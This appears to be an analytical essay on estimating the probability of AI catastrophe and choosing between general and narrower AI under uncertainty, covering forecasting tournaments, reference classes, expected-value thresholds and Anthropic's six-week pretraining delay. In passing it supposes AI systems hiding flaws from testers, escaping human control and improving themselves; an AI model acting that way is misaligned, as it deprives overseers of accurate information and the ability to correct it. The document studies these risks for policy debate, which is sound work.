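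Because the answers would not be known for a long time, the tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. Earlier experiments found this worked about as well as ordinary scoring for questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. However, it rewards accuracy only if better evidence leads people toward the same answer. Where there is little evidence, the safest strategy may be to copy the median from the last tournament.

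### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate the risk. People who become AI researchers often believe that AI can change the world, which makes it easier for them to believe that AI could end the world. Many keen forecasters also belong to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major threat.

A survey of a Harvard audience shows how much results depend on who takes part. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Even before the talk, the median risk estimate among the 89 people who answered both before and after it was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, but they also answered a different question,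 which required them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median moved into the 60–80% range, but the mean rose by only about six percentage points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. This fits with the tournament, where people with settled views rarely changed them.

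Selection can also push estimates down. Kestin and Soares note that AI researchers may be inclined to think they can solve the problem, and that people who consider AI too dangerous may avoid working on it. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and leave them aside. They argue that people who want to restrict AI have to justify their figures, whereas people who don't propose restrictions have less to prove. This argument concerns who should bear the burden of proof, and it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate.

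Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens. They conclude that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of a range. But both scoring methods reward people for reporting the average of their range, as the essay's notes acknowledge. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 0.1% and 10% sure that it is 10% should report about 1.1%. This is 11 times the value they consider most likely, but it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

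### What a number adds

An employee of Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, replied to the essay, arguing in part that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. Testing these claims requires asking how small "negligible" is and how large the increase would be.

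Numbers can also show what would change someone's mind. The reply describes two people who disagree about AI. The sceptic puts the existential risk at one in a million and gives only a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise that risk estimate a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. The other person puts the risk at 10%, thinks such an attack is 80% likely, and would raise the estimate only to 10.2% if it happened.

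The sceptic's figures are also inconsistent, which the reply doesn't mention. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards gives a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have spotted this if the sceptic had said only that the risk was tiny and that a huge cyberattack would be worrying.

The reply's best real example is the war in Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023. The figure reached 45% by 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while some journalists were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February.

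This example shows that a forecast can be useful even when the reference class is uncertain, so people don't always need a clear precedent before using numbers. It is weaker evidence for the usefulness of forecasts about AI extinction, because the forecasters could follow Russian troop movements and it was clear within weeks who was right. A single success also can't show that 70% was the correct figure. Checking that would require looking at many forecasts of 70% and seeing whether about 70% of the events happened.

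### Borrowing from other events

If AI has no perfect reference class, a forecaster can try several imperfect ones. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (May 2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff looked for past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and counted how often they ended badly. The table gives his ranges and weighted averages over fifty years.

| Compared with | What he estimated | Range | Average |
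|---|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species, such as humans | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Asteroids, bioweapons and other alleged threats | Chance of human extinction | 0% to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0% to 0.10% | 0.07% |
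| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0% to 58.5% | 2.3% |

Each comparison leaves out something important. The arrival of humans killed off many large animals, but those animals hadn't built the humans and couldn't inspect or retrain them. An asteroid has no goals and can't respond to people's attempts to stop it. A car with faulty brakes doesn't hide them from testers, as an AI system might.

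The row on inventions seems the most natural comparison, but it has to produce a probability from a record with no extinctions. Freitas-Groff used a standard formula, in which n is the number of earlier inventions that seemed threatening:

chance that the next one causes extinction = 0.5 / (n + 1)

One way to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity is to count the comparable earlier inventions that didn't, call that number n, and calculate 0.5 / (n + 1). Nine inventions give 5% and 81 give 0.6%, so the estimate depends on someone's judgement about whether dynamite, the aeroplane or genetic engineering belongs on the list. The 0.5 comes from an assumption about the risk made before looking at any cases. Another common assumption gives 1 / (n + 2), which nearly doubles both estimates. The record is also biased, because nobody would be here to count an invention that had wiped out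 humanity.

Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the comparisons. He concluded that most of the comparisons don't support a risk above 50%, but that the risk is high enough for concern without appealing to a tiny chance of an enormous loss. He called the work rough and encouraged readers to adjust the results.

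He also estimated the share of humanity's current resources that AGI would control, using comparisons such as the share of land that people use and the share of assets that companies and governments hold. His estimates ranged from 5% to 60%. They are more relevant to control than estimates of extinction are, but people could willingly put AI in charge of resources and still be able to take them back.

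Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a forecaster's conclusion depends on. For example, someone who expects extinction has to rely heavily on what humans did to other animals.

His work partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor by showing that a forecaster can start from recorded events instead of an unexplained feeling. But his highest estimate is nearly 1,700 times his lowest, compared with the 20% variation they describe for car insurance. The result depends mostly on the choice of comparison, which supports their view that governments can't justify a specific figure in this way.

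### How the 2022 forecasters did

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The participants had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. On this and three other tests of AI, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

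The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are only weak evidence that their low estimates of extinction were also wrong, because faster progress mainly affects whether and when general systems arrive. Their answers on Carlsmith's premises suggest that the low estimates come mainly from confidence that people would keep control, and none of the 38 results tests that confidence. The participants also didn't underestimate every technology, since they were too optimistic about clean energy.

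Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone using the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters'. The most accurate participants were also about as worried about existential risk as the least accurate, so their records could not be used to choose between a high estimate and a low one. This is what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

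Combining forecasts did help, as the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But it didn't clearly beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining works when everyone may share the same bias, and the underestimates of AI progress show that forecasters can share one.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI in some areas. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP's median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Results soon after the survey closed suggested this was much too low. The combined forecasts that the AI Futures Project gathered from a different group for 2025 did better. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*,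 they were about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

### What governments could use

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's scores on realistic tasks or its effects on employment. These events happen often enough for people to learn who predicts them well. But it is difficult to choose an event that matters and then define it. Forecasters on Metaculus once gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

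LEAP had the same difficulty with a forecast about regulation. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, and the question covered only first releases. An official who read only the headline probability might have thought the event had happened.

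Governments have to judge how likely extinction is even if they refuse to forecast it. AI Impacts points out that any decision to speed up or regulate a technology is a bet on its benefits and harms. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives an example from national security. In its survey, 61% of practitioners thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. That judgment compares two probabilities, even if the practitioners never wrote them down.

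A government needs to know how much a policy would change the probability of an outcome, and even a reliable overall probability leaves that out. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay uses asteroids as an example. If everyone were certain that people would deflect a dangerous asteroid, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme would still be a terrible mistake. Many AI forecasts likewise include an unstated guess about what governments and companies will do.

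Forecasts would be more useful for policy if forecasters estimated the risk both with and without a particular policy. LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios come close to this. The experts' estimates, 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one, suggest that they see real value in slower progress, but they weren't estimating the effect of a law that slows AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology is difficult, which would also make dangerous systems harder to build later in the century. A law might only delay those systems or move the work to another country.

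## Choosing between the paths under uncertainty

Governments and companies have to decide how to develop AI without a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster. They can still work out how high that probability would have to be for narrower systems to be the better choice. That threshold depends on how much people would lose by doing without general systems and how bad the disaster would be.

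### The break-even probability

Suppose general systems would bring a benefit B if all goes well, but have a probability p of causing a disaster with a loss L instead. Narrower systems would bring only a share s of the benefit. They would have a probability q of causing the same disaster, perhaps because criminals use them to design a pathogen. The expected value of each path is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

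general path = (1 − p) × B − p × L

narrow path = (1 − q) × sB − q × L

Rearranging these shows that the narrow path is better when:

p > [B(1 − s) + q(sB + L)] / (B + L)

In the numerator, B(1 − s) is the benefit people give up by choosing narrower systems, and q(sB + L) is the expected loss from the remaining risk.

With B set to 1, L is a multiple of the benefit. If narrower systems keep 70% of the benefit and have a 1% risk of disaster, the threshold is 0.507 / 21, or about 2.4%, when L is 20, and 0.317 / 2, or about 16%, when L is 1. The table shows how the threshold changes with the other inputs.

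| Share of benefit kept (s) | Risk with narrower systems (q) | Threshold for p if L = 1 | Threshold for p if L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 16% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 1% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 1% | 36% | 4.3% |
| 70% | 5% | 19% | 6.4% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. But the choice depends as much on the size of the loss as on p. Two people who both put p at 10% should choose different paths if one thinks the loss from a disaster would equal the gain AI could bring and the other thinks it would be 20 times as large. They might differ because one counts only people alive today and the other also counts everyone who might live in the future.

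As L grows, the threshold falls toward q rather than zero. At L = 1,000, it is still about 1.03%. An enormous loss is therefore a reason to prefer narrower systems only if they are less likely to cause it, and q must include the chance that somebody turns a collection of tools into a dangerous agent.

The share s is just as uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The share might be close to 1 if a system like Bengio's Scientist AI could find those cures without acting on its own, but much lower if the cures depend on agents that run their own experiments.

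### Rivals, knowledge and permanent losses

The formula assumes that somebody chooses once for the whole world. In practice, if one company or country holds back, a rival may just build the general system instead. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the example of a developer who sees an 80% chance of success if it builds quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If a rival is certain to go ahead, then by the developer's own estimates, stopping doubles the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%.

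The result changes if the rival might also hold back. Let r be the chance that the rival builds the system after the developer holds back. The risk is then 0.4 × r, so holding back is safer whenever r is below 50%. An agreement between rivals can therefore make holding back the safer choice by lowering r below 50%. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools such an agreement would need.

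The commenter also reports that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at about 15% to 25%. Those figures are far above the 2.4% threshold, so anyone who accepted them along with a loss of 20 would need an argument about rivals to justify carrying on. But the example assumes that the careful developer's success protects everyone from the careless one. It also ignores the developer's effect on the race. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set a good example, it also induces others to race.

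Waiting may also help people learn the true value of p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, L is 20, and the narrow path is as in the first row of the table. The average p is 10%, so the narrow path is better, with an expected value of 0.493. But if people start with narrower systems and research then reveals p, they can switch to general systems in the 1% case, where the expected value is 0.79. The option to switch raises the average to about 0.64. If research can distinguish the two cases, this gain is about 15% of the entire benefit of general AI, minus any losses from waiting.

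Starting with narrower systems keeps open the option of building general ones later, whereas permanently losing control would rule out going back. However, delay causes permanent losses too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Slower development of new medicines would mean more deaths like his, which faster progress afterwards couldn't reverse.

### Guarding against the worst case

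Some people would avoid arguing about p by comparing each path's worst outcome. The strictest version of this approach, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can't be used to choose between the paths here, because both can end in the same disaster as long as q is above zero. A more useful version is to choose the path that makes the disaster less likely, which requires people to agree only that p is greater than q.

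Häggström defends this kind of caution by comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In his view, the only safe response is to stop, and he compared Amodei's September call for slower progress to braking to 50 km/h. After Amodei gave details in November, Häggström (2026) revised that figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

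This rule is flawed because it gives the benefits no weight. If p were 1.1% and q were 1%, following it would mean giving up general systems to avoid an extra risk of one in a thousand, even if narrower systems kept only a tenth of the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" compares such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. If extinction is treated as an infinite loss, any policy that makes it even slightly less likely seems justified, whatever people must give up for it. This is a good objection to the rule, but it doesn't apply to people who want caution because they think the risk is 10%.

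The analogy of a car in fog also leaves out rivals, since it has only one car. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a form of precaution that takes them into account. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. This answers part of the objection about rivals, but it relies on officials being able to tell whether China is determined to race or is only bargaining hard.

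### Resilience and better evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prepare society to absorb harm from AI, wherever it comes from, an approach they call resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that for years anyone could download software tools that found security flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used these tools too, and had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Governments could now help hospitals, schools and power companies use AI to find flaws in their own systems. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would help against a dangerous pathogen whether or not AI had designed it.

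The alternative they have in mind is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. For nuclear weapons, this has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it has worked as well as it has partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. They think AI has no comparable bottleneck, whereas Aguirre thinks specialised chips are one. They also warn that a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat nonproliferation and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared.

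In the formula, resilience mainly reduces L. If quick repairs to power grids and hospitals cut the loss from 20 to 1, the threshold rises from 2.4% to 16%, and people can accept more risk from general systems. But resilience can't reduce the loss from a disaster from which nobody can recover. The AI Futures Project expected in 2025 that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor assume it can't. If that happens, stronger hospitals and power grids won't help much. Resilience therefore protects much better against criminals than against an uncontrollable general intelligence.

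Some forms of resilience could make a superintelligence harder to control. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that making powerful models widely available carries this risk, but they favour it so that a few companies don't hold all the power. They admit that governments have invested little in resilience so far. Building resilience requires legislators, agencies and many private organisations to work together, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by decree.

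Narayanan and Kapoor's other priority is to reduce the uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may likewise be zero, and that research could help show whether it is. They would fund studies of how criminals use AI, require companies to report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The earlier example of the 1% and 19% cases shows why such evidence can be valuable. But astronomers could measure YR4's path safely, whereas some of the most important evidence about a superintelligence might become available only after somebody had built one.

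### Policies that suit many estimates

Incident reporting is useful whether the risk is 0.1% or 30%, so people can support it without agreeing on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer policies like this, which do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) applies a similar idea to a longer list of policies, including technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

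Aryeh Englander, a researcher who studies how to estimate such risks, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. In that case, a government that took only the steps a sceptic would accept might do far too little. People can also disagree about which policies belong on the list. Noahpinion recommends extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, but someone who thinks the race is the main danger might greatly regret that policy.

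Choosing between general and narrower systems is harder because neither is better across the whole range of estimates. One approach is to compare the regret of each choice, which is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. The table uses a loss of 20 and the same narrow path as before.

| True value of p | Value of general path | Value of narrow path | Regret if people chose general | Regret if people chose narrow |
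|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.895 | 0.493 | 0 | 0.402 |
| 3% | 0.370 | 0.493 | 0.123 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.100 | 0.493 | 1.593 | 0 |

Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should choose the narrow path, where it is 0.402, compared with 1.593 for general systems. But if nobody credible put p above 3%, the largest regret from general systems would be only 0.123, and they would be the better choice. The rule doesn't require an agreed estimate of p, but someone still has to decide which estimates to consider, and including a single high one can reverse the result.

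### Setting the threshold first

Englander suggests that policymakers first decide at what probabilities they would act differently. For example, they might take only cheap precautions below 1%, require licences above that, and ban some systems above 10%. They would then collect a range of plausible estimates. If every estimate fell between the same two thresholds, they could stop, because a more precise figure wouldn't change what they did. Otherwise, they would split the problem into smaller questions, such as how hard alignment is, and investigate the ones most likely to affect the decision.

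This procedure shows when a disagreement matters. The 2022 tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI, 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, fall on opposite sides of the 2.4% threshold, so with a loss of 20 it would be worth finding out who was right. With a loss of 1, the threshold is 16% and both groups should favour general systems. (The comparison is rough, because p covers other disasters as well as extinction.)

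Englander acknowledges that setting the thresholds is much harder than explaining why they are needed. They depend on the loss L, s and q, which people dispute as much as p, and L depends partly on moral values that forecasts can't supply. Someone who already wanted a ban could also choose a value of L large enough to justify one. Fixing the thresholds before anyone collects the estimates makes this easier to notice. It also forces people to say how much they think is at stake, which most published probabilities leave out.

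### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (its internal numbers) from theft. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

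Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with the models they already have.

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable, which could provide more time. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effects of such waits if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, so their results aren't independent of Lifland's.

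| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures provides nearly that much time, mainly because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

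However, a delay that gains little time can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to make the model safer. Amodei believes that people can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices, and rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed. If he is right, p in the formula depends partly on what developers do. If the benefits of general AI were spread evenly over 50 years, a six-week delay would lose about 0.23% of them. With a loss of 20, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced p by about 0.01 percentage points. With a loss of 1, it would have to reduce p by about 0.12 percentage points. Almost any real improvement in safety would be enough, so people with very different estimates of p could support the delay.

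This doesn't show that the improvements will be large. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that careful work will be enough without arguing for it. Outsiders also can't tell from the announcement how much the delay changed Anthropic's plans. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company would have spent those weeks refining already pretrained models even without the delay.

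The calculation also leaves out the delay's effect on Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up much of a company's lead, even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. A rule that bound every company would spare Anthropic most of that loss. But to gain the year or two that Amodei wants, the rule would also have to restrict the research companies do with the models they already have.
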